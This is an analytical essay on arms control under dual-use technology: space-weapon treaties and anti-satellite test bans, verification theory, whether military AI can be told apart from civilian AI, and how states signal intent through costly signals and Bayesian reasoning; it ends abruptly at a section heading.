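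### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China revived the idea of a general ban in February 2008, when they presented a draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space (PPWT) at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus. They revised the draft in 2014. Parties would promise not to place any weapon in space and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects.

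The 2014 text defines a weapon in space as an object, or part of one, produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. Critics argue that some objects are neutral in themselves. A debris-removal craft with a robotic arm would be legal because its makers produced it for a peaceful job. It would become a weapon if converted, but the conversion might consist only of new orders.

The United States rejected both drafts. After objecting to the definition, it argued that nobody could verify the ban with existing technology. Russia and China had partly conceded this in a 2006 paper that called verification technically difficult and very expensive and suggested leaving it for later. The 2014 draft said only that the parties might add verification measures in a separate protocol.

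American officials also objected that the draft would not stop a state from developing, testing or storing ground-based missiles that can hit satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, thirteen months before it proposed the treaty. The draft's ban on using force would apply to these missiles, but a party could keep them ready and break the ban within minutes of deciding to.

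Defenders of the draft can point out that the Outer Space Treaty had no verification for orbit either, but states would be more tempted to cheat on the draft. Few generals in 1967 wanted nuclear bombs in orbit, whereas an ordinary weapon near an enemy's satellites would be useful at the start of a war. Such a weapon would also be harder to recognise than a nuclear bomb.

### From weapons to behaviour

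Britain led an attempt to avoid having to define a space weapon. In December 2020 the UN General Assembly adopted the British-led resolution 75/36 by 164 votes to 12, with Russia and China voting against. The resolution asked governments to describe which actions in space they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. Under this approach, a state could object to a satellite's behaviour without first proving that the satellite was a weapon.

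Destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, which fly straight up from the Earth to hit a satellite, were the easiest action to single out. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite with one. The test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests, and about three dozen states later made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for resolution 77/41, which called on all states to join them. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

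A test of this kind is easy to detect because infrared satellites pick up the launch and radars count the fragments. At a meeting in July 2026, Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian government lawyer, compared it with the nuclear explosions that states banned in 1963. In both cases, he argued, governments had seen the harm and could observe the forbidden act. The 1963 treaty had also succeeded by covering less than its negotiators first wanted. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's account of the meeting, reports that Canada had submitted a paper on turning the promise into a treaty.

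#### How far has the moratorium held?

No state is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile from Earth since November 2021. Schmeichel attributed this partly to the national promises, but the evidence for that is thin. Four states have carried out such strikes this century: China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. If strikes had continued at random at that rate, the chance of a five-year gap would still have been between a quarter and just over a third. An earlier gap, between the American test of 1985 and the Chinese test of 2007, lasted more than 21 years, and no formal promise was in force for most of that time.

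Of the four, only the United States has made the promise. Most of the other states that made it had no such missile to test, so they gave up little. Russia and China have refrained without promising to, perhaps because their tests drew criticism, because debris endangers their own space stations and satellites, or because their missiles already work.

The promise also allows tests that don't destroy a satellite. A state may fire the same missile at an empty point in space or, in what it calls a missile-defence test, at a target that never enters orbit. In July 2014 China announced a successful missile-defence test, which the United States called a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon. The moratorium avoids such disputes about purpose by not covering these launches.

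It does not cover weapons fired from orbit either. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that China tested a weapon in low orbit in October 2026 without creating a dangerous debris field. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, confirmed the test and said that China had tried to mask it with a launch from the ground. Reuters' sources described an attempt to shoot down a missile, but *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the missile from the ground was the target or only a distraction. Paparo called the test the first use of a weapon from space, although the Soviet Union had fired a cannon from a space station in 1975.

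States have complied with the moratorium's terms for five years while continuing to develop weapons it does not cover. The moratorium is still useful because debris from a single test can threaten everyone's satellites for decades. But other governments can learn very little from a state's compliance about whether it is preparing to attack satellites.

### Binding limits or rules of conduct?

Russian and Chinese diplomats have consistently argued that rules of conduct are the wrong remedy. They say a term like "responsible" has no fixed meaning and lets Western governments judge everyone else. They also say that a ban on tests favours states that have already tested, because those states can keep their weapons. They want a binding treaty that keeps weapons out of space before anyone deploys them there, and they have long warned that the United States would do so.

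Part of that warning came true in September 2026, when Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". He did not say whether they worked by collision, jamming or some other means. Ynet's *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space* (2026) reported that China and Russia accused Washington of fuelling an arms race and called for space to stay free of weapons. The Russian-Chinese draft would have prohibited such weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that the Outer Space Treaty prohibits them only if they are nuclear or otherwise capable of mass destruction.

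The draft would also apparently have prohibited the weapon that China fired from a satellite a few weeks later. Russia's high-speed release of an object in 2020, which the United States called a weapons test, raises similar doubts about the draft's other sponsor. Meink defended the American programme by saying that the United States had held back for years, hoping others would too, while China kept testing. Each side can therefore point to the other's weapons as proof that restraint fails. This does not show that a treaty would have failed, because nobody was bound by one. But Meink's announcement illustrates the problem of enforcement, because even after he disclosed that the weapons were already in orbit, outsiders could not tell which satellites carried them.

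States do not always have to choose between binding law and rules of conduct. Canada's proposed test ban would be a binding rule about behaviour. Russia and China are more convincing when they say that voluntary promises are easy to drop, and the United States is more convincing when it says that a treaty must forbid something people can recognise.

### The United Nations working groups

The dispute has shaped every United Nations forum on the subject. A working group on responsible behaviour met in 2022 and 2023 and ended without a report. Russia blamed this on the concept of responsible behaviour itself, according to *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* (2025) by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation. Most other states considered the discussions a success.

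A smaller group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, did agree on a report in 2024. This was the group that suggested verifying dual-use systems by monitoring their use as well as their characteristics. For satellites, that could mean comparing a craft's manoeuvres with its declared job, which telescopes and radars can already do in part. According to the text reproduced in the *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, the experts also concluded that their work could serve as a reference for negotiating a binding agreement, including one against placing weapons in space. But they had only agreed on a list of elements that states could take into account, which is much easier than agreeing to binding rules.

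Before the experts finished, the General Assembly had set up two rival working groups, one for each approach, which it later merged. The combined group, open to all member states, meets for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028 to discuss the prevention of an arms race in outer space "in all its aspects". The merger was meant to move states past their dispute over whether to pursue laws or norms, and whether to focus on weapons or behaviours. But *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) describes a first session that stumbled, and a later article that West co-wrote found only cautious progress in July 2025, with procedural compromises and silence on key threats.

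The third session, from 6 to 10 July 2026, had close approaches on its agenda but produced only draft language, with no agreed rules. Pakistan presented its first proposals for the group's final recommendations, which combined basic obligations for a possible treaty with voluntary norms. The proposals covered uncoordinated close approaches only as a general principle, to which diplomats would add technical detail later. The recommendations are not due until mid-2028, so the lack of decisions in July was not in itself a failure.

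The next session, planned for November, did not make up for it. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026) cited the trade publication Breaking Defense's assessment that the second year of talks had yielded "arguably very little". Jessica West, the Project Ploughshares researcher who had followed the group from the start, said the opposing governments seemed to be living in two different worlds.

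### Proposed rules for close approaches

The most detailed proposals for July came from outside governments. Reitmann's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* based its draft rules on a database of suggestions that states had made since 2012. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) listed voluntary commitments, one of which goes considerably further than Reitmann's text. Most of the rules could be checked against events that trackers have already recorded.

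| Proposed rule | What outsiders would compare | A case it would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the timing and trajectory of close approaches in military tests and exercises | The notice and the tracking data | Cosmos 2581 and 2583 flying within metres of each other in 2025 |
| Register any smaller satellite carried for later release | The UN register and the number of objects in orbit | Cosmos 2542, which released Cosmos 2543 in 2019 |
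| Announce releases in advance | The notice and the tracking data | The high-speed release of July 2020 |
| Agree any physical contact with the target's owner | The tracking data and the owner's account | A foreign craft towing away a working satellite, which has not yet happened |
| Make no close approach without consent and coordination (Secure World Foundation) | The tracking data and the target operator's account | Cosmos 2612, Luch and the American GSSAP satellites |

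Reitmann also asked states to follow ISO 24330 for operations involving contact, and his draft cites it for trajectories that avoid collisions. ISO 24330 is a 2022 international standard on close approaches and satellite servicing. Such standards suit companies that service satellites, because their customers and insurers want the job done safely. A military operator has no such customer, and a craft could follow every safety rule while intercepting a nearby satellite's signals.

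The Secure World Foundation suggested that states give advance notice under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, in which they already agree to tell the United Nations about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities. The UN would pass each notice on to every government, whereas governments might miss a notice posted on a national website. However, Article XI requires disclosure only as far as it is "feasible and practicable", so a defence ministry can usually find grounds to withhold information.

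These rules would make the purpose of an approach less important, though they would not establish it, because an operator who approached another satellite without giving notice or requesting consent, as the rule required, would break it whatever the reason. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 did something similar for warships. A dishonest operator could still announce an inspection and use it to rehearse an attack, but the victim would have time to move or ask questions.

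The difference between the two consent rules matters most in practice. Cosmos 2612 came within about a kilometre of ICEYE-X36 but is not known to have touched it, so Reitmann's rule on contact would not have applied. His rule on notices would have applied only if the Russian operation counted as a test or exercise, and Russia could have denied that it was either. The Secure World Foundation's commitment would clearly have covered the approach, but it would also have stopped the United States from sending GSSAP satellites to photograph foreign craft without permission. Russian and Chinese operators would have had to give up such inspections too, and all three countries would have lost one of their best ways of finding out what the others have in orbit.

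## Which features of a technology make its uses hard to tell apart?

Jervis thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if the weapons that protect a state looked different from those that let it attack. States content with the existing order could recognise one another by buying only defensive arms. An aggressor would have to build offensive weapons first, which would warn its neighbours. Negotiators could also single out and ban weapons that are mainly useful for attacking.

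Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, with little success. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Robert Jervis's test for a defensive weapon was whether it could keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Fortresses mostly pass, and so does Russia's broad railway gauge, which complicates supply for an army crossing the border in either direction. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify. They sound defensive, but Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

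He thought the distinction was still worth making where possible. Land-based nuclear missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or the other side's missiles in a first strike, so owning many of them revealed little about a government's plans. Submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate for many military targets, and hunting the other side's submarines took separate equipment. A state that wanted only to deter attack could buy submarine missiles without the equipment for hunting submarines, although it might want some of that equipment to protect its shipping.

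This test is hard to apply to a computer chip because a chip cannot itself cross or hold a border. Hickey argued that outsiders must first determine whether a state is using the technology for civilian or military purposes.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

If outsiders cannot tell two uses apart from a distance, the owner could let them come and look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states so seldom do this when arming costs them so much. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Each round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the first state will keep a deal only if

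[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is what the two states save by making a deal instead of arming or fighting, and G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being punished. The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the largest reward the cheater could then lose. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

Dual use makes this condition harder to meet in two ways. Weapons that resemble civilian equipment lower τ, because the other state is less likely to recognise them, and equipment that converts quickly to military use raises λ. Inspections can raise τ, but they also reveal information that would help the inspecting state in a war. Beyond some level of access, that state would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the deal. For example, if deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but inspections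 that achieve more than 40% reveal too much, no inspection scheme will work. The model implies that without this exposure some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could look everywhere.

In the 1990s, inspectors verifying that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction needed access to his palaces and to the security office that both guarded him and concealed Iraq's weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. It had none, and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of hostile intent when the inspection itself would be dangerous to the government refusing it.

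The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided this problem because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

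### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe traced these two problems, detecting cheating and disclosing secrets, to two properties of the technology itself. Distinguishability determines how closely outsiders must look, and it has four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas some microbes used in peaceful research are also weapons.
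- **Development pathways.** Two products are easier to tell apart if they need different designs, factories or production methods.
- **Deployment patterns.** Armed forces may keep their version in different places or handle it differently.
- **Conversion speed.** Slow conversion gives outsiders more time to notice.

A technology's integration into the armed forces and the civilian economy determines how much a close inspection would reveal. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other drones and the state's capacity to build more in wartime. Integration depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, the cost of producing and fielding one more unit. Marginal cost matters because cheap technology spreads. Vaynman and Volpe scored military and civilian integration separately.

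Vaynman and Volpe then tested the theory on all 24 technologies they identified as weapons or weapons platforms in the modern era. Five of them changed character over time and are counted twice, making 29 episodes. They wrote a case study of each, scored it high or low on both properties, and recorded whether states reached an agreement and how they monitored it. The two-by-two table here shows the four combinations of scores, with a count of the outcomes in their data.

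| | Civilian and military uses easy to tell apart | Civilian and military uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Permissive zone: agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Detection constraint: agreements in 3 of 6 |
| **Widespread uses** | Disclosure constraint: agreements in 16 of 16 | Dead zone: an agreement in 1 of 5 |

The permissive zone contains early space technology and, from 1970, long-range rockets. In the detection cell, states have to inspect each other closely but can accept being inspected. The nuclear and chemical treaties both have intrusive inspections. The sixteen episodes in the disclosure cell include aircraft, artillery and warships. Three ended in limits that the victors of a war imposed on the losers. In the others, governments relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see, for instance by confining them to certain ports or border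 zones.

In the dead zone, states need close inspection but cannot accept it. This group includes cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970, where talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The only agreement in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

### How missiles came to look different from space rockets

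Over time, long-range rockets moved into a category that makes agreements easier to negotiate. In 1962 American intelligence analysts reported that they had identified the main sites of the Soviet space programme. But the programme shared its boosters and launch facilities with the Soviet missile force, so the analysts could not tell what a site's rockets were for just by finding it. When the two governments discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile bases. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

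Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became less alike. Space launchers grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. Missiles moved into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in the 1970s the two governments agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

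Coe and Vaynman had argued that the same change happened because better satellites let each side count the other's missiles without help. Vaynman and Volpe replied, in effect, that satellites had already found the launch sites in 1962, and that the 1971 intelligence estimate focused on differences between the rockets rather than improvements in the cameras. This is good evidence that appearance mattered. But counting every silo accurately enough for a treaty is harder than finding a few large launch sites, so better satellites probably mattered too.

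The failure in 1964 also had a political cause. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By the 1970s the two forces were roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity made a deal more attractive, but argue that it cannot explain why verification was such an obstacle in the first round and not in the second.

### How well does the evidence support the theory?

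Vaynman and Volpe judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly supported their theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. However, they coded the cases themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. They published their code book and case studies in an online appendix, so others can score the cases again.

The evidence is much stronger for distinguishability than for integration. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the 11 where they were not. Integration should separate the difficult cases from the hopeless ones among those 11. States reached agreements in three of the six cases expected to be difficult and one of the five expected to be hopeless. If the four agreements had fallen among the 11 episodes at random, a gap at least that large would have appeared about a third of the time. Integration does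 better at explaining what kind of monitoring states accept, which is closer to what the theory was meant to predict.

Even that small gap depends on the decision to classify chemical technology and modern biotechnology differently. The two have identical scores in the data. Both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and both are rarely used by armed forces and widespread in civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology in the detection cell because its weapons had a narrow military role, but biological weapons also had a narrow role, and they put biotechnology in the dead zone. Moving chemical technology to the dead zone would make the two cells almost equal, with agreements in two of five episodes and two of six. It would also put a treaty with intrusive inspections where the theory predicts none. Moving biotechnology to the detection cell instead would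 help the theory, because the dead zone would then contain no agreements.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory awkwardly for another reason. The theory predicts that states in the dead zone will reject most forms of arms control, yet they banned a whole class of weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this as moderate support for the theory because the ban cannot be verified. That is a fair judgement of the treaty, since the Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept making biological weapons. But this part of the theory is difficult to refute if both a weakly verified agreement and the absence of an agreement count in its favour.

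Motor vehicles are a doubtful case too. Vaynman and Volpe count them as strong support, although the summary of results lists no attempt to limit them. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles also produced no agreements, but Vaynman and Volpe scored those as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive. It is hard to see why states would have wanted to limit motor vehicles either. If motor vehicles are excluded, the dead zone has four episodes.

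In a later book, Vaynman addressed some of the politics that the theory leaves out, arguing that domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. If so, the same technology could lead to different treaties depending on when governments negotiate.

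### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe concluded that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They expected military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell the difference. But AI will be part of so many weapons and products that governments would fear what even limited access might reveal.

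The reasoning is plausible, but "insurmountable" overstates the evidence. AI was not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and they described AI mainly as a technology that enables other capabilities. They also wrote that technology does not determine whether states cooperate. Their data support a prediction that AI agreements will be difficult to verify, especially those that limit who may have the technology. They suggested regulating behaviour instead, but acknowledged that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

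Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote his paper in 2024, used the same framework and did not directly dispute the verdict, but he argued that the answer varies across the four stages of a model's life.

The inputs are data, algorithms and compute. Hickey rated algorithms lowest, partly because a finished model fits in a fairly small file that somebody could copy unnoticed. Compute does slightly better. A large training run uses a lot of power and gives off heat, but these signs show only that somebody may be training a model, not why. The data used for fine-tuning can be more revealing. A model trained further on satellite pictures of missile launchers is probably for military use, whereas the general text used in the first stage of training doesn't point to any particular use.

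Capabilities become harder to classify as models improve. Hickey compared AI models with Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. This limit helped the United States signal in 2009 that it was worried about Iran, not Russia. A general model that can track one kind of missile may be able to track another, so deploying it sends no such signal. Even in the Aegis case, Russia later complained that the launchers at the land-based sites could also fire cruise missiles.

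How easily outsiders can tell an AI model's uses apart depends mainly on whether it is built into hardware. A model built into a weapon comes with equipment that outsiders can recognise, test sites they can watch and physical limits on what it can do. Software alone has none of these, and a customer chatbot can become a tool for analysing intelligence.

For the deployment stage, Hickey asked how specialised the military version is and how far civilian progress spills over into military power. He expressed this spillover as a ratio, y/x, where an x per cent improvement in civilian models raises military capability by y per cent. A ratio close to one means that civilian and military uses are hard to separate. He thought the ratio was low in 2024, when military use was very limited. Armed forces have adopted such models much more widely since then, so the ratio has probably risen.

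In the table below, only the second column reports Hickey's ratings. The rest are judgements based on his descriptions, since he did not score his stages on Vaynman and Volpe's attributes. In the four middle columns, "low" means that the attribute gives outsiders little help in telling civilian from military use. In the last column, "high" means that an inspection would expose a lot.

| Stage | Hickey's rating of distinguishability | Physical characteristics | Development pathways | Deployment patterns | Conversion speed | Integration |
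|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Very low for algorithms, low to medium for compute | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Capabilities | Falls as models become more general | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Use cases: software | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Use cases: hardware | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Deployment | Depends on specialisation and spillover | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

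The "low" scores for conversion speed are the most certain, because a data centre can switch jobs almost at once and fine-tuning a model takes little compute compared with the original training. The "medium" for deployment is less certain. Armed forces have to test a model, connect it to older systems and retrain staff, but these delays should shrink with practice. Inputs get a "medium" for deployment patterns because a data centre on a military base looks different from a commercial one, although an army could rent commercial capacity.

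The degree of AI's integration is also a matter of judgement, because its range of uses and its costs support different answers. AI has a very wide range of uses, and running another copy of a model is cheap, but training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations do it. Inspecting a site used only for training might reveal little about anything else, as with a nuclear plant. Inspecting a data centre that also serves banks, hospitals and government departments would reveal far more.

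By these measures, AI built into weapons is closer to aircraft and artillery, which states have managed to limit, than to cyber weapons. Hickey therefore preferred limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. But he warned that inspectors would still struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could change the software after they left.

This approach does not help with the flaw-finding model in the hospital example, because the model is entirely software and attacking with it involves no recognisable weapon.

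The rocket case suggests that a technology can leave the dead zone if its military and civilian versions grow apart. Missiles grew apart from space rockets largely for military reasons, since a silo protects a missile from attack but is no use for launching astronauts. Some military AI may also grow apart from civilian AI. A drone has little room for chips and cannot always wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so it may need a smaller, specialised model. But for planning, research and hacking, an army has good reason to use the same general models as everyone else.

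## What can a state's behaviour reveal about its intent?

When equipment looks the same whatever its purpose, outsiders have to judge a state's intent by its behaviour. One act rarely settles the question, because peaceful and hostile states do many of the same things. But they may do them at different rates, and outsiders can use that difference as evidence of intent.

### What an unannounced approach reveals

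Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

odds of hostility after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if hostile) ÷ P(evidence if benign)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a hostile state would do something divided by the probability that a benign state would. If both kinds of state are equally likely to do it, the ratio is one, and the act should not change anyone's estimate of the state's intent, however alarming it looks.

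Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of close approaches between satellites are hostile, and that operators leave 80% of hostile approaches and 10% of benign ones unannounced. Out of 10,000 approaches, 500 would be hostile, 400 of them unannounced, and 9,500 would be benign, 950 of them unannounced. About 30% of unannounced approaches (400 out of 1,350) would therefore be hostile. That is six times the 5% rate for all approaches, but treating every unannounced approach as an attack would still be wrong more than two times in three.

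Now suppose that states agree to announce their approaches, and that benign operators leave only 1% unannounced. The number of benign unannounced approaches falls to 95, and the chance that an unannounced approach is hostile rises to about 81%, even though hostile operators behave as they did before. Failing to announce an approach becomes evidence of hostile intent because the rule removes most of the innocent reasons for it.

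Hostile operators would probably adapt by announcing some of their approaches. If they announced 60% of them, the chance that an unannounced approach is hostile would fall to about 68%, and about 3% of announced approaches would be hostile.

| Illustrative case | Hostile approaches left unannounced | Benign approaches left unannounced | Chance that an unannounced approach is hostile | Chance that an announced approach is hostile |
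|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Rule, good compliance by benign operators | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| Rule, hostile operators adapt | 40% | 1% | 68% | 3.1% |
| Rule, weaker compliance by benign operators | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |

An attacker that adapts by announcing its approaches gives up surprise. If hostile operators announced 99% of their approaches, as benign operators do, observers could not infer intent from the notices, but nearly every target would be warned.

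Poor compliance by benign operators does more damage in this example. If they leave 5% unannounced instead of 1%, the 81% drops to 46%. A peaceful state that photographs foreign satellites without announcing it therefore makes hostile states harder to recognise.

The answer also depends on the observer's starting estimate of the chance of hostility, and nobody has a reliable count of hostile approaches to base it on. Under the rule with good compliance, correct reasoning from the same unannounced approach would take one observer from a 1% chance of hostility to 45% and another from 20% to 95%.

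### Cheap talk and costly signals

States also act to influence what others conclude. A promise of peace is usually cheap talk, because a government planning an attack can make it as easily as any other. A costly signal is an action that a hostile actor would find too burdensome to imitate. The burden must be heavier for a hostile actor than for a peaceful one, so using fuel to reach another satellite doesn't qualify, because an attacker and an inspector need the same amount.

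*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands, for instance by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do. Mobilising troops suits threats better than reassurance, since a state that wants to look harmless gains little from it.

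Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, discussed a case in which Germany stated its position privately and in noncommittal terms, so its leaders staked no reputation at home and made no explicit sacrifice. He argued that such messages can still carry information. A threat may drive the other state to arm or look for allies, so a government has a reason not to make one idly.

#### How much should a state risk first?

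The main theory of reassurance comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated his model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
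|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does best by cheating, whatever the other state does. A benign state prefers to cooperate, but only with a partner that also cooperates. If the two states meet only once and the partner is benign with probability t, cooperating brings a benign state 2t − (1 − t) on average and cheating brings it t, so it should cooperate only if t is at least one half.

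Two states that trust each other less than that can begin with another deal. Let the first deal be worth α times as much as the second. With these payoffs, the first deal identifies the benign states if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If the first deal's value is below the lower limit, a hostile state would gain by behaving well in it so that it could cheat in the second. If the value is above the upper limit, a benign state would not dare to cooperate in the first deal. When t is one third, the first deal must be worth between two-thirds of the second deal's value and twice that value. When t is 10%, it must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second deal's value.

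The range never closes completely, so Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other. But it becomes very narrow when the states most need it. Two governments that distrust each other would have to judge the relative value of two treaties quite precisely, which critics call the "Goldilocks problem".

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player knew whether their own payoffs were benign or hostile and how likely their partner was to be benign. As Kydd's theory predicts, benign pairs cooperated most often when the first round had medium stakes. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85%.

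But benign pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes the shortfall harder for optimists to dismiss.

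#### Gorbachev's concessions

The usual historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. He gave up little in his early proposals, but in 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and that December he announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. A government planning to expand would have needed those forces, whereas one that wanted security and lower military spending could give some of them up.

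Accepting inspections may also have been a signal. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argued in *Trust or verification?* that accepting verification is an act of trust because it makes a state vulnerable. On this account, verification requires some trust first, though people often treat it as a substitute for trust.

American intelligence agencies thought instead that Gorbachev wanted relief from the arms race so that the Soviet Union could rebuild its economy and compete again later. A hostile but nearly bankrupt government might well have signed the same treaty, so the treaty is weaker evidence than it first appears. This explanation fits the arms talks better than the domestic reforms Gorbachev proposed in 1988. Those reforms, which included competitive elections and an independent judiciary, threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation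 on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, Bowen (2021) likewise argued that policymakers believed such signals when the sender had made itself politically vulnerable at home.

### Are intentions knowable at all?

Some scholars think no such signal can justify confidence. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, held that states must "assume the worst" about their rivals because no higher authority will protect them if they guess wrong. Rosato (2015) argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its plans.

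Rosato's policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) describes the limits of the possible clues to a state's intent. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals doesn't help much, since a state that wants only security may seek it by destroying a rival. Great powers seldom make deep cuts in their arsenals, and they break the rules of the institutions they join. Past conduct is a good guide only while the leader, goals, domestic politics and international situation all stay the same. Even peaceful states have reason to hide their plans, because looking dangerous may deter an attacker.

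Kydd and Charles Glaser, another theorist of the security dilemma, were among four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016). Glaser had earlier argued that assuming the worst is risky, because a state that arms against a benign neighbour may start a spiral of hostility that cooperation would have avoided. He and Kydd also pointed to actions, such as cutting forces or buying mainly defensive weapons, that hinder an expansionist state's aims more than a peaceful one's.

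Almost any act is consistent with both good and bad intentions, as Rosato rightly argues, but under Bayes' rule it is still evidence if one kind of state is more likely to do it. Many weak clues can also add up, though Rosato tried to rebut this in the chapter *Against Optimism*. Three independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a hostile state, multiply the odds of hostility by eight. If a deceptive government arranged all three, however, they may be little more informative than one.

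Much of the dispute is about how much confidence is enough. With the payoffs above, a benign state needs a 50% chance that its partner is benign before it cooperates. If it lost nine points instead of one when cheated, it would need a 90% chance. Glaser and Kydd are more persuasive than Rosato when a state could survive misjudging its partner, but less so when it might not.

His objection about the future is harder to answer because real governments change leaders and intentions, whereas Kydd's model assumes that a state is either benign or hostile throughout. Under that assumption, good behaviour in the first deal is a reliable guide to behaviour in the second.

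### Which signs did governments rely on?

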